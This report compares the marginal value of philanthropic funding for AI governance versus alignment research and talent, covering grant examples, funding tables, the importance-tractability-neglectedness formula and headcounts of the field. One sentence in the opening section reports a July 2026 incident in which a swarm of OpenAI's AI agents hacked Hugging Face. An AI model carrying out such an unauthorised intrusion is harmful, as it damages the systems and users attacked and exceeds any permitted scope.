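# Comparing the marginal value of funding AI governance and AI alignment talent

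## What choice do AI safety funders face?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm. A small group of philanthropic funders pays for much of the work done outside AI companies and governments. They can fund technical research on making AI systems behave as people intend, and training for the people who do that research. They can also fund work on governance, which covers the norms, laws, policies and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI. Money spent on research can't also be spent on policy, so funders have to judge where the next dollar would do more good, given what others already fund.

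Developers train AI models on huge amounts of data rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, and nobody can yet guarantee that a model will do what its makers want in every situation. Researchers call work on this problem alignment. Without progress on it, powerful models could act in ways that people struggle to anticipate or control, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Philanthropists who fund this field worry most about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

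Cari Tuna and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, are the main source of money for Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder. In Forbes India's *Change agents*, Tuna described intense competitive pressure to push AI forward and a need for companies and countries to coordinate to manage the risks. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that the original case for this funding, about ten years ago, rested on a low probability of a very big outcome. Critics in the industry think such fears are overstated. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. The hack fell far short of extinction, but Berger thinks recent events bear out his colleagues' predictions.

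### Three kinds of grant

A governance grant funds policy research, advocacy, standards, international coordination or the training of policy staff, with the aim of influencing how governments and companies regulate and develop AI. An early example is the $2,869,940 that Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025) put into the 2022 round of its Technology Policy Fellowship. The programme offered training, mentoring and a paid full-time placement of six or twelve months in the Washington area. Its first class of 15 fellows worked on AI or biosecurity policy in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. If the grant paid only for that class, each fellow cost about $191,000. The size of the grant is roughly in line with later practice. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, typically offered between $200,000 and $2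 million a year for one or two years.

A talent grant pays for courses, fellowships, stipends and mentoring that bring people into AI safety research. In 2025 Coefficient gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that started in 2022. Manifund, a grant platform, reports this figure in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of the field's funders last updated on 1 November 2026. By that date BlueDot had itself made 95 "career transition" grants to people moving into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. These totalled $5.65 million, an average of about $59,000 each.

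A technical agenda grant pays a team or laboratory to pursue a particular line of research on making AI systems safe. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Resolution wants to combine careful experiments with alignment theory that is partly automated by AI systems. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power the work needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Resolution also aims to find out why alignment is hard, so the grant could succeed by producing unwelcome findings.

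The Resolution grant is more than fifty times the size of the fellowship grant. The fellowship grant dates from years when the field had far less money, and a laboratory, unlike a congressional placement, has to buy computing power and compete with AI companies for staff. The difference in size therefore shouldn't be read as a judgement about the relative worth of the two.

### Where the kinds overlap

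Policy fellowships are hard to classify. A funder could count them as talent funding because they train people, but those people go to work on policy. *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, a 2022 overview of the field, puts policy fellowships under field-building, which it separates from both research and policy work. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, whose initial funder was Open Philanthropy, is hard to classify for the same reason. It trains people with technical expertise and helps them into Senate offices, federal departments and think tanks, as the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* describes.

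Coefficient's own categories of governance and capacity building also overlap. According to My Research Connect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund*, its main AI fund supports technical safety research, governance and policy, and capacity building, which means growing the supply of people and organisations. But the governance call for proposals also covered training and mentoring, and Coefficient Giving's *Capacity-building grants for AI risk* is open to applicants from AI governance as well as technical alignment. The organisers of a course for future policy staff could have applied to either programme, and the course's budget would have counted as governance under one and talent under the other.

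Technical research and regulation also overlap. A model evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do, for instance whether it can break into a computer network. Researchers use the results to see if a safety method works, and a regulator can use them to decide whether a company may release the system. Redwood Research, a technical laboratory that Coefficient supports, helped analyse the Hugging Face attack. Berger argues for funding such groups partly because they build expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and regulators could later hire their people.

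Policy work can also influence research. *The longtermist AI governance landscape* lists getting governments to pay for safety research as a possible governance intervention. The UK government's AI Security Institute now leads the Alignment Project, which has over £27 million, some of it from OpenAI and Microsoft, for about 60 technical projects. If advocates helped create a fund like that, their governance grant indirectly funded technical research, though a simple tally of spending would not show this.

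Within governance there is a line that matters more than it may seem to, between working out which policy is best and getting one adopted. *The longtermist AI governance landscape* describes a spectrum:

- strategy research looks for good high-level goals;
- tactics research looks for plans to reach them;
- policy development turns a plan into a precise request to policymakers;
- advocacy tries to get the request accepted;
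- implementation is the work of civil servants or companies who carry it out.

One example in the overview is a commitment to keep AI out of nuclear command systems. A researcher might show convincingly that such a commitment would help, yet change nothing because no official acts on the research. An advocate can also get a policy adopted that turns out badly and limits what governments can do later, a danger the overview raises.

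US law also separates research from advocacy. Gifts to a 501(c)(3) charity are tax-deductible, but the charity may lobby only within limits. A 501(c)(4) organisation may lobby freely, but its donors get no deduction. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* points out that some partisan groups and candidates cannot take certain kinds of institutional money and need small donors. For them, a thousand dollars from a private citizen may be worth more than a much larger sum that a foundation cannot give.

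### What the next dollar does

Marginal value is the good that the next dollar or person adds to a field. The average value of the dollars and people already there can be a very misleading guide to it. Suppose, for example, that a training programme and a policy institute each have $2 million a year, and that their results could be scored in common units.

The training programme took the best applicants first, so its first million did 100 units of good, its second did 60, and a third would do 20. At the policy institute, the first million did 50 units, the second did 46, and a third would do 40. A donor with one more million should give it to the policy institute, where it would do twice as much good, even though the training programme has averaged 80 units per million against the institute's 48.

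Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with a grant and what would have happened without it. Suppose another funder would have given the policy institute its third million anyway. The donor's gift then frees that funder's money. If the other funder gives it to the training programme, the world gains 20 units, so the donor's gift was worth 20 units, not 40. If the other funder leaves the money in the bank, the gift has achieved nothing for now. If there was an even chance that the other funder would have funded the institute, and its freed money would go to training, the expected value of the donor's gift is 30 units.

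Some funders now write such schedules down. On Lightcone Commons, a platform that started in 2026, each participant draws a curve for every applicant showing how much the participant values additional money for it. Zvi Mowshowitz, an evaluator for the platform who is enthusiastic about it, explains in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that the funders then take turns giving to whichever remaining opportunity they value most. The curves record judgements, in units that nobody has measured.

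Global health funders set a threshold that a grant must clear, which gives the public a rough indicator of marginal value. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* reports that Coefficient Giving lowered its threshold in 2026 from 2,000 times its benchmark to 1,000 times. For AI, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder is finding many opportunities above its threshold, but gives no multiple that outsiders could track from year to year.

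Claims about counterfactual impact are hard to check. Berger told Smith that safety infrastructure like Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropy. That is plausible, though he runs the organisation that paid for much of it, and the claim is about philanthropic money as a whole rather than what one more million would add now. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which argues for donating to Horizon, comes closer to the marginal question, claiming that extra money can add impact there "without necessarily displacing other funders". It also reports that every fellow who finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. This is a good result, but some of them would surely have gone into policy anyway, and only the others count towards the programme's counterfactual impact.

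Credit is even harder to assign when several funders support one organisation. FAR.AI, a research group, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that it had secured over $30 million in commitments during 2025 from backers including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If each backer claimed full credit for FAR.AI's work, the claims would add up to several times what FAR.AI did.

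### How much money there is

The table lists the larger funders in Manifund's digest of 1 November 2026. The amounts include only their giving to AI safety, as far as Manifund could separate it from their other giving.

| Funder | Where the money comes from | 2025 | Expected 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Tuna and Moskovitz | $409M | $1B |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
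| Longview Philanthropy | Major donors whom it advises | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | Own funds (Swiss non-profit) | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors | no figure | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | $35M | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | Several funders, Tallinn and Moskovitz among them | $0 | $45M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | about $15M | $40M |
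| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M |

Four smaller funders, including BlueDot and Manifund, should add about $33 million in 2026. Adding up all the funders gives totals of roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient's giving more than doubles between those years, but its share of the total falls from nearly three-quarters to a little over half.

These totals are uncertain. Manifund describes its numbers as often best guesses from public information, and several of the 2026 entries are plans. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page that it has since taken down. Macroscopic also gives to causes outside AI, and its $100 million is an upper limit for all its focus areas. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate that builds on more than $130 million in grants that the foundation said in June it was finalising. By November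 it had still not published a list of them. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the foundation's much larger pledge, at least $1 billion in 2026, also covers health, jobs and community programmes. Forecasts in this field can also be far off. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected its main 2026 round to recommend between $14 million and $28 million, but the round recommended $63 million.

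The same dollar can also appear twice. When Coefficient gives to BlueDot and BlueDot passes money on to individuals, both may record it. The same could happen with the Tactical Opportunities Fund, which makes some of its grants through Manifund. Manifund thinks these repeats don't change the overall picture, which seems right given Coefficient's size, but they could distort comparisons between the smaller rows. Different rows can also share a donor. Moskovitz, whose fortune is behind Coefficient, also supplied $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round.

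The largest figure in the table depends on which grants are counted. Manifund reached $409 million by adding up two of Coefficient Giving's public grant lists. Coefficient's own total for 2025 is $351 million, which it describes as funding for technical safety, security and field-building, without mentioning policy. It committed another $352 million under the same headings in August 2026 alone. The table doesn't show how any funder divided its money between governance and technical work, and it leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety research.

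Much more money may be coming. If Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares as planned, new philanthropic assets could reach $370 billion, according to an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that Smith cites. Spending a tenth of that each year would provide roughly $40 billion for all causes together, and Berger says he has almost no idea how much would reach Coefficient. His organisation is preparing anyway, arguing that grantees need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. EA Funds closed its Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026 and opened a Transformative AI Fund for both technical safety and governance. It is likewise making early-stage grants to build the field's capacity before the money arrives.

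## How do importance, tractability and neglectedness give a marginal value?

Budgets show which side has more money, but not where another dollar would do more good. To estimate that, funders in this field usually start with three criteria: importance (how much is at stake), tractability (how far extra work helps) and neglectedness (how little others already spend). Many people use these as a loose checklist, but with careful definitions they become three numbers whose product is the marginal value.

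### The formula

Coefficient Giving created the framework, and 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, worked out a quantitative version. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* calls importance "scale" and tractability "solvability". In the terms used here, the factors are:

- importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources
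- neglectedness = proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Importance is the good done per share of the problem solved, tractability is the share of the problem solved per proportional increase in resources, and neglectedness is the proportional increase in resources per extra dollar. When the three are multiplied, the shared terms cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar.

Suppose that solving a problem completely would do 1,000 units of good, that the world spends $100 million a year on it, and that 10% more spending would solve another 0.5% of it. An extra $1 million would increase spending by 1%, which would solve about 0.05% of the problem and do about half a unit of good.

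Owen Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, derived almost the same formula in a different way. He asked what a dollar of research today is worth if it might bring a solution forward by a year, and got kB/z, where B is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner, z is all the money spent on the problem so far, and k is a constant for tractability. He hadn't set out to reproduce the three factors, and he took the match as some evidence that they are robust. But his derivation assumes that a dollar's chance of success is proportional to 1/z, and the neglectedness term comes from that assumption.

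In a 2016 talk, Cotton-Barratt expressed the formula using calculus. Tractability becomes an elasticity, the proportion of a solution gained from a proportional increase in work, and neglectedness becomes one divided by the total amount of work.

### Logarithmic returns

The formula holds for any numbers, because it only splits a fraction into factors. It becomes useful once a funder assumes how returns change as a field grows. The usual assumption is logarithmic returns, meaning every doubling of spending does the same amount of good. Going from $1 million to $2 million then achieves as much as going from $100 million to $200 million.

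If a field spends S dollars, the good it does is k·ln(S) plus a constant. The slope of that curve is k/S, so the next dollar adds k/S of good. Here k combines importance and tractability, and 1/S is neglectedness. Doubling the spending adds k·ln(2), or about 0.69k, whatever the starting point.

In *Theory behind logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt offers a reason why returns might follow this curve. He imagines a field with many separate problems whose difficulty ranges over several orders of magnitude. If about as many problems cost $10 million to solve as cost $1 million, and the harder ones aren't systematically more valuable, then each tier of problems brings about the same benefit as the last for ten times the money. He mainly discusses research fields, but he also mentions lobbying for a range of related policy changes, so the argument could apply to both AI governance and alignment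 talent.

The logarithmic approximation doesn't require people to pick their problems well. Cotton-Barratt tried a toy model of a field with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, in which workers spread their effort evenly over all of them. When total spending doubled from 1,000 units to 2,000, the value of the next unit fell by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2 under logarithmic returns. With 200 such problems, it fell by a factor of 1.9. He warns that the approximation can break down near the beginning or end of a field.

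In a hypothetical year, funders spend $400 million on technical work and $100 million on governance. The next technical dollar is worth k for technical work divided by 400 million, and the next governance dollar is worth k for governance divided by 100 million. The governance dollar is therefore worth more unless k for technical work is at least four times k for governance.

| k for technical work ÷ k for governance | Better use of the next dollar | Extra money before the two sides are level |
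|---|---|---|
| 1 | Governance, by a factor of 4 | $300M to governance |
| 2 | Governance, by a factor of 2 | $100M to governance |
| 4 | Equal | None |
| 8 | Technical work, by a factor of 2 | $400M to technical work |

The last column matters to anyone with a large budget because, even with equal constants, governance loses its advantage once both sides have $400 million. Under logarithmic returns, the best split is proportional to the constants, so a funder who believes the technical constant is four times as large should be content with $400 million for technical work and $100 million for governance.

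The factor of four depends heavily on the shape of the returns curve. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* reports that Open Philanthropy treated returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, but used a gentler curve for GiveWell, the global health charity evaluator, in which the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to spending raised to the power 0.375. With that curve and the same hypothetical budgets, governance's advantage from neglectedness shrinks from 4 to about 1.7, which a fairly modest difference in tractability could overturn. Oesterheld (2020), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, points out more generally that it is difficult to infer the value of a marginal dollar from total spending, because curves of diminishing returns differ in scale and shape.

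The estimate also has to account for spending by AI companies. If they do another $400 million of safety research, as useful as what philanthropists fund, the next dollar for technical work is worth k divided by 800 million. A funder can calculate this by including the companies' money in S, or by leaving it out and halving tractability, because a 10% rise in philanthropic spending now increases useful work by only 5%. 80,000 Hours usually does the latter. Leaving out the companies' money without halving tractability would make technical work look twice as valuable as it is.

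### Two approaches to one problem

People have mainly used the framework to compare different problems, such as malaria and factory farming. Governance and technical work are two approaches to the same problem, which removes much of the uncertainty from comparing them. Nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is or how much the long-run future is worth, but both numbers multiply the value of each approach, so they largely cancel out.

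*Factoring cost-effectiveness* explains why this helps. The ratio between the values of two causes can be much easier to estimate than either value if the doubts about them have a common source, as with cutting carbon emissions and helping communities adapt to climate change. Even if each cause could be worth anything from 1 to 100, the ratio need not range all the way from 1/100 to 100.

The stakes don't cancel completely, though, because governance and alignment work may address different parts of the risk. An essay on AI governance from the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford, contrasts several views of that risk. In one, a single system far more capable than people emerges quickly, and the priority is the safety expertise and culture of the few groups likely to build it. In others, the harm comes through nuclear instability, mass surveillance or competition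 that no single developer controls, and existing institutions matter much more. A funder who holds the first view will tend to give technical work a larger k than a funder who holds one of the others, even if they agree on the total risk.

Most of the comparison therefore depends on tractability and neglectedness, and people mostly guess tractability. Cotton-Barratt writes tractability as p/ln(y/z), where z is total spending so far and p is the chance of success by the time total spending reaches y. He tried this on nuclear fusion, using $5 billion a year in spending, $1 trillion a year in benefits and an even chance of success by the time total spending had grown a hundredfold. Dividing by annual spending, as he recommends for quick estimates, gave about $22 of benefit per dollar.

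Because of the logarithm, even large errors about difficulty have a limited effect on tractability. Suppose alignment has an even chance of success after a hundredfold increase in total spending, and a governance goal has an even chance after a tenfold increase. Governance is then only twice as tractable. Errors about p matter more, because tractability is directly proportional to it. If the governance goal has a 10% chance of ever succeeding and alignment has a 50% chance, with equal costs, then alignment is five times as tractable, which more than offsets a fourfold advantage in neglectedness for governance.

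*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that someone who thinks one cause is a hundred times more tractable than another must believe that the first is unusually tractable, that returns are far from logarithmic, or that nobody has a feasible plan for the second. Some funders might well think there is no feasible plan for alignment, or for an international agreement. They should then debate whether such a plan exists, since spending figures won't help answer that.

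A factor of four is a small difference by 80,000 Hours' standard. 80,000 Hours scores problems on a logarithmic scale on which two points mean a factor of ten, so a factor of four is about 1.2 points. It is reasonably confident in a ranking when the totals differ by four points, a factor of 100, and treats a gap of three points or less as more of a close call. Shared stakes should make a comparison within AI safety more precise than that standard implies, but the comparison still depends on tractability, which 80,000 Hours describes as typically the hardest factor to score.

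Changing a problem's boundaries can also mislead. 80,000 Hours warns that narrowly defined problems tend to look better than broad ones. Splitting a $100 million governance field into ten equal parts leaves each with $10 million, so each seems ten times as neglected. But each part covers a tenth of the work, so its k is a tenth as large and k/S is unchanged. A part looks better than the whole field only if its own budget is combined with the whole field's k.

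### Do the criteria still help at this level?

Critics object both to using neglectedness and to separating it from tractability. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that neglectedness is a weak proxy when other funders are well-informed, fairly rational and share one's values, because they will already have moved money to wherever it does the most good.

This objection is a serious one in AI safety, where one funder, Coefficient, supplies over half the money and funds both governance and alignment. If Coefficient has split its budget so that the last dollar on each side does equal good, then the smaller budget is smaller because its k is smaller. k/S would be the same for both, and a donor who looked only at S would wrongly favour the side with the smaller budget. 80,000 Hours concedes that neglectedness is a good sign only if others neglect the area for bad reasons,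 but it thinks society's ways of doing good are inefficient enough for this to be common. That defence is weaker when the neglect comes from a funder who uses the same three criteria than when it comes from society at large. A donor who wants to rely on neglectedness here needs a reason why the large funder can't or won't fill the gap, such as the legal limits on lobbying money.

The donor also has to guess how other funders will respond. Cotton-Barratt assumes for simplicity that they won't, but says this assumption could be wrong in either direction. Early work can attract money by showing that an area is promising, or lead other funders to leave because the best opportunities have been taken.

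A second dispute is about the structure of the framework. Halstead, a critic, holds that neglectedness is better understood as one of the things that determine tractability. He has a point if tractability means the share of a problem that a dollar solves, because multiplying that share by importance already gives the dollar's marginal value. *Understanding and evaluating EA's cause prioritisation* (EA is effective altruism, the movement in which the framework spread) replies that scale, neglectedness and tractability can plausibly be seen as the three factors that together determine marginal cost-effectiveness, so all three need attention when returns diminish. It adds that there is often little or no difference between judging causes this way and judging interventions by their cost-effectiveness.

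The two sides can agree mathematically, since they are dividing up the same product. In practice, they differ over which guesses are easier to make. Few people could say what share of the alignment problem another $1,000 would solve, but the effect of doubling the field's budget is at least easier to picture. For a particular grant with a measurable result, such as the number of fellows placed in government offices, a direct estimate is simpler and doesn't require defining the whole field. 80,000 Hours accepts this where good data and a common outcome exist, but says such estimates are extremely hard for work such as political advocacy and original research, the two things an AI safety funder is choosing between.

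### When research and policy need each other

The value of research depends on policy, which the separate curves used so far for each side don't capture. The Future of Humanity Institute essay says that work on AI competition and work on AI safety are sometimes substitutes and sometimes complements. If countries and companies stop racing, developers have less reason to cut corners, so there is less for safety researchers to do. But technical methods for verifying what an AI system is doing could make an international agreement possible.

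Suppose researchers have a 50% chance of finding a method that works and, independently, policy has a 20% chance of getting every leading developer to use whatever method exists. If safety requires both, the chance of success is the product, 10%. Raising the policy chance by one percentage point adds 0.5 points to the chance of success, and raising the research chance by one point adds 0.2, so an equal gain is worth more on the weaker side.

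If either one alone would be enough, the chance of success is 60% and the ranking reverses. An extra point for research now adds 0.8 points to that chance, while an extra point for policy still adds 0.5. Two funders who agree on how well each field is doing could therefore disagree about the next grant, because one thinks good policy could succeed without good research and the other doesn't.

If we multiply levels of spending instead of probabilities, the earlier rule barely changes. Let the good done be T^a × G^b, where T is technical spending, G is governance spending, and a and b measure how strongly each one matters. Another dollar of governance spending raises the good done by a fraction b/G, and another dollar of technical spending raises it by a/T. If governance gets $100 million and technical work gets $400 million, the next dollar still does more good in governance unless a is at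 least four times b. Unlike before, a gift to either side also makes the other side's next dollar more valuable.

A minimum function gives quite different marginal values. Suppose every $8 million of research needs $1 million of policy work to put it to use, and any excess on either side adds nothing. Governance spending of $100 million could support $800 million of research, but research has only $400 million, so another governance dollar is worth nothing even though governance has a quarter as much money. If every $2 million of research needed $1 million of policy work, half the existing research would be unused and only governance money would help. Neglectedness is the same in both cases, so a funder would also have to know how much policy work a given amount of research needs.

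Few real fields are that rigid, since researchers sometimes get their methods adopted without any policy staff, and officials can act on old research. But the closer a field is to that case, the more sense it makes to plan both budgets together. 80,000 Hours advises large groups to think this way, asking what the ideal allocation is and which direction to move in, because a group, unlike an individual, can spread over several areas. The Future of Humanity Institute essay also argues for a broad portfolio, partly because it is so uncertain which dynamics will matter most.

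### Thresholds and young fields

Some problems give no benefit until somebody solves them completely. For example, a method that aligns an AI system in nearly every situation may be useless if it fails in the one that leads to disaster. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* shows that returns on such problems can still be logarithmic in expectation if nobody knows how much spending a solution needs. Cotton-Barratt treats each doubling of total spending, within some range, as equally likely to include the amount needed.

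If a field has spent $400 million without success and might succeed at any point up to $10 billion, the next $1 million has about a 1 in 1,300 chance of solving the problem on this model. If the field reaches $800 million without success, the chance falls to about 1 in 2,000. Earlier dollars are therefore worth more than later ones, even though nobody sees any progress along the way.

The smoothing fails when people know roughly where the threshold is. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a task that can't succeed until a long, predictable stretch of work is complete. Legislation can be similar, since a bill that faces a filibuster in the US Senate needs sixty votes and its supporters usually have a fair idea of how many they have. Funding that takes the bill from 40 votes to 45 may achieve nothing, even though funding that wins the sixtieth vote may get it passed. The vote count is then a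 much better guide to the value of extra funding than k/S.

Very small fields cause a different problem, because k/S goes to infinity as S approaches zero. The most valuable field would then be one that nobody has ever worked on. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that at least $1 million already goes to any problem, unless a thorough search shows otherwise. The *Neglectedness* entry in an effective altruism reference work lists a related essay by Saulius Šimčikas, *A cause can be too neglected*.

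The worry is that returns may increase with funding. A new policy group has to hire people and earn officials' trust before anyone acts on its advice, so its second million may do more than its first. The Future of Humanity Institute's essay estimates that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research lies outside the research findings, such as in expertise, credibility and trained people. If these build on one another, increasing returns in a young governance field are quite plausible. More broadly, according to the neglectedness critique, there is generally less reason to expect diminishing returns in altruistic work than in a market. By contrast, 80,000 Hours thinks diminishing returns are the norm for whole problem areas and increasing returns are more likely inside single organisations. It adds that early work has extra value because it shows how solvable a problem is.

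If a field has increasing returns, a large gift can do more good per dollar than a small one. Suppose a field's results grow with the square of its spending until spending reaches $200 million. At $100 million, an extra dollar does only two-thirds as much good as it would at $150 million, so a small donor acting alone might do better elsewhere. But a funder who gave the other $100 million would quadruple the field's results. A large funder should therefore compare whole programmes, because the value of the first extra dollar understates the average value of the dollars that follow.

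### Work that may do harm

The formula can give a negative value, since extra work can make a problem worse, but 80,000 Hours' scores can't represent a loss because they are logarithmic. Even the lowest tractability score, zero, stands for solving 0.01% of the problem when effort doubles. Ranking AI policy work by adding up these scores therefore leaves out the possibility that it backfires.

The estimate can easily include the chance of harm. If a governance grant has a chance h of doing as much harm as a successful one does good, its expected value is multiplied by 1 − 2h. With the earlier budgets of $400 million and $100 million and equal constants, governance keeps its lead as long as 1 − 2h is more than a quarter, which means h is below 37.5%. If h is above 50%, the grant does harm on average, and neglectedness makes the harm greater because each dollar has more influence in a small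 field.

Technical research needs the same adjustment. A method that makes AI systems easier to control could also make them easier to sell, which could bring dangerous systems sooner. If a technical grant had a 20% chance of doing as much harm as the good it would otherwise do, its expected value would fall to 60% of the original figure. Governance would then have the higher expected value as long as its own chance of doing equal harm was below 42.5%.

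## Which side is more neglected, and can it absorb more money?

To use the k/S rule, a funder has to know S, the resources already going to each side. The available figures come from a few people who searched websites, LinkedIn profiles and grant databases. Their results differ widely, mostly because they sort the same work into different categories.

### Counting people

Stephen McAleese has made the broadest headcount. In 2022 he estimated that about 300 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety and 100 on everything else, which includes governance research, policy work and advocacy. By September 2025 his estimates were roughly 600 and 500. The technical side had doubled in three years, while the non-technical side had grown fivefold and was nearly as large.

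McAleese used Google and an AI research tool to list 70 technical and 45 non-technical organisations, then estimated from their websites how many staff worked on AI safety. This leaves out people who do safety research at places that don't describe themselves as safety organisations, such as ordinary university departments. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley group, said it had about 18 technical staff, where McAleese had estimated 10, and that many Chinese groups were missing. A member of a Cambridge centre that McAleese had credited with 25 non-technical staff thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant. If those two cases are typical, the technical count is too low and the governance count too high. However, the list also inflates the technical count by including Apart Research, a technical group, twice, with 10 people in one entry and 40 in the other.

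McAleese's lists can be used to check how the ratio changes depending on which employers are included. The large developers here are Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and the government bodies are the UK's AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

| Who counts | Technical | Non-technical | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone outside the large developers and government bodies | 480 | 384 | 1.3 |
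| Adding the developers' teams | 570 | 404 | 1.4 |
| Adding the government bodies too | 620 | 489 | 1.3 |
| All technical staff against advocacy organisations only | 620 | 79 | 7.8 |

Governance is slightly more neglected in the first three rows. Including the developers' teams widens the gap because most of their safety staff do technical work. Including government bodies narrows it again, mainly because the European AI Office has about 50 people working on governance. A difference of 1.3 or 1.4 is well within the errors that commenters found in the lists, and a small difference in tractability would outweigh it.

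The gap is much larger in the last row. McAleese labelled only nine non-technical organisations as advocacy groups, with 79 people between them. Most of the other non-technical staff work in research institutes, government offices and think tanks. The claim that governance is neglected may therefore be true of advocacy but barely true of governance as a whole.

### Researchers and advocates

Jason Green-Lowe found a similar imbalance within US AI governance. In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a 2025 series of posts, he estimated that the field had 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He was confident that the true ratio was between 3 and 4.

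He sorted people mostly by job title. A "fellow" or "policy analyst" counted as a researcher, and a "government relations associate" or "communications director" as an advocate. He split managers and support staff according to what their organisation did. He left out government employees, technical researchers and organisations that mainly recruit or train people. He kept the list of names private because some organisations prefer a low profile, so outsiders can't easily check it.

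His exclusions affect the ratio but don't reverse the result. He omitted the ten staff of his own group, the Center for AI Policy, because he expected it to run out of money. Counting them all as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1. He also omitted the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and counting them as researchers would raise it to 4.0. Also counting the 64 researchers at three British research groups, on the grounds that much of their work applies to US policy, would raise it to about 5.2.

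Counting people by job title can miss advocacy done by researchers. Green-Lowe adjusted for this by assuming that 200 researchers each spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and are half as effective at it as professional advocates. That still left about 180 researchers to 65 advocates.

He thinks the ratio is backwards, because research in this field helps only if someone uses it to change what governments and companies do. He compares researchers to surveyors. One surveyor can help a thousand builders, but if there are five surveyors and one builder, a sixth surveyor adds almost nothing. He also ranks work by its distance from a government decision. Talking to legislators is one step away, drafting a bill is two, commenting on somebody else's proposal is three, and writing general papers about AI risk is at least four. Each extra step is another point at which the work can fail to affect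 the decision.

This argument depends on how much research helps advocates. If the field's policy influence is A × R^b, where A is the number of advocates, R is the number of researchers, and b measures how much research helps each advocate, then another advocate adds R/(bA) times as much influence as another researcher. With Green-Lowe's numbers, that ratio is 3.6/b. If b is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes each advocate about 41% more effective, and one more advocate is worth about seven more researchers. The two are worth the same only if b is 3.6, in which case doubling the number of researchers would make each advocate about twelve times as effective.

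That seems too high for general papers on AI risk, so the formula favours Green-Lowe. But the formula assumes that research works only through advocates. Officials at the European AI Office or the UK institute can read a paper themselves, and companies can adopt a testing method without anyone lobbying them, so research could have many more users than the 56 US advocates. The formula also assumes that the sixtieth advocate is as good as the tenth. Green-Lowe wants many researchers to become advocates, yet he says that people who choose research often lack the social skills of the best advocates. If that's true, much of the growth in advocacy would have to come from people already in politics.

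A widely repeated figure about the imbalance has less evidence behind it. It comes from *AI Safety Landscape and Strategic Gaps*, Dickens's 2025 review of 34 areas of work and 77 organisations for the research group Rethink Priorities. The executive summary, which Rethink Priorities prepared, puts funding for implementation at less than 10% of funding for all research, citing "quick estimates". In the body of the report, Dickens says he made no serious attempt to estimate how much work goes into research and how much into policy and advocacy, though his impression was that research gets far more.

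McAleese's headcount gives the 10% figure some indirect support. The 79 people in advocacy organisations are about 8% of the technical and other non-technical staff combined, excluding the government bodies' governance staff. But implementation also includes drafting laws and helping officials carry them out, and some organisations that McAleese labelled "governance" do this work. An advocate may also cost less than a technical researcher who needs computing power, so the share of money could be lower than the share of people.

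### Three grants out of 158

In 2026 a writer urging donors to support lobbying groups made a much stronger claim about Coefficient Giving. The writer found only three policy grants among the 158 listed for 2025 on the page for the funder's main AI fund, or under 2%. The three went to RAND, a large US research institute; the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy; and Training for Good, for a policy fellowship.

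A commenter soon named five more grants of over $1 million each, to the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, Global Shield, the Center for a New American Security, the research centre GovAI and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. The commenter added that there might be others. The writer admitted that searching the page for the word "policy" had not been a robust method, but pointed out that all the organisations named seemed to be 501(c)(3) charities, which can legally do only limited lobbying.

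Both of them had a point, because they were counting different things:

| Definition | Coefficient grants in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Found by searching for "policy" | 3 |
| Governance in the broad sense | at least 8 |
| Governance without training or journalism | at least 6 |
| Advocacy, judging by the grant's title | at least 1 |
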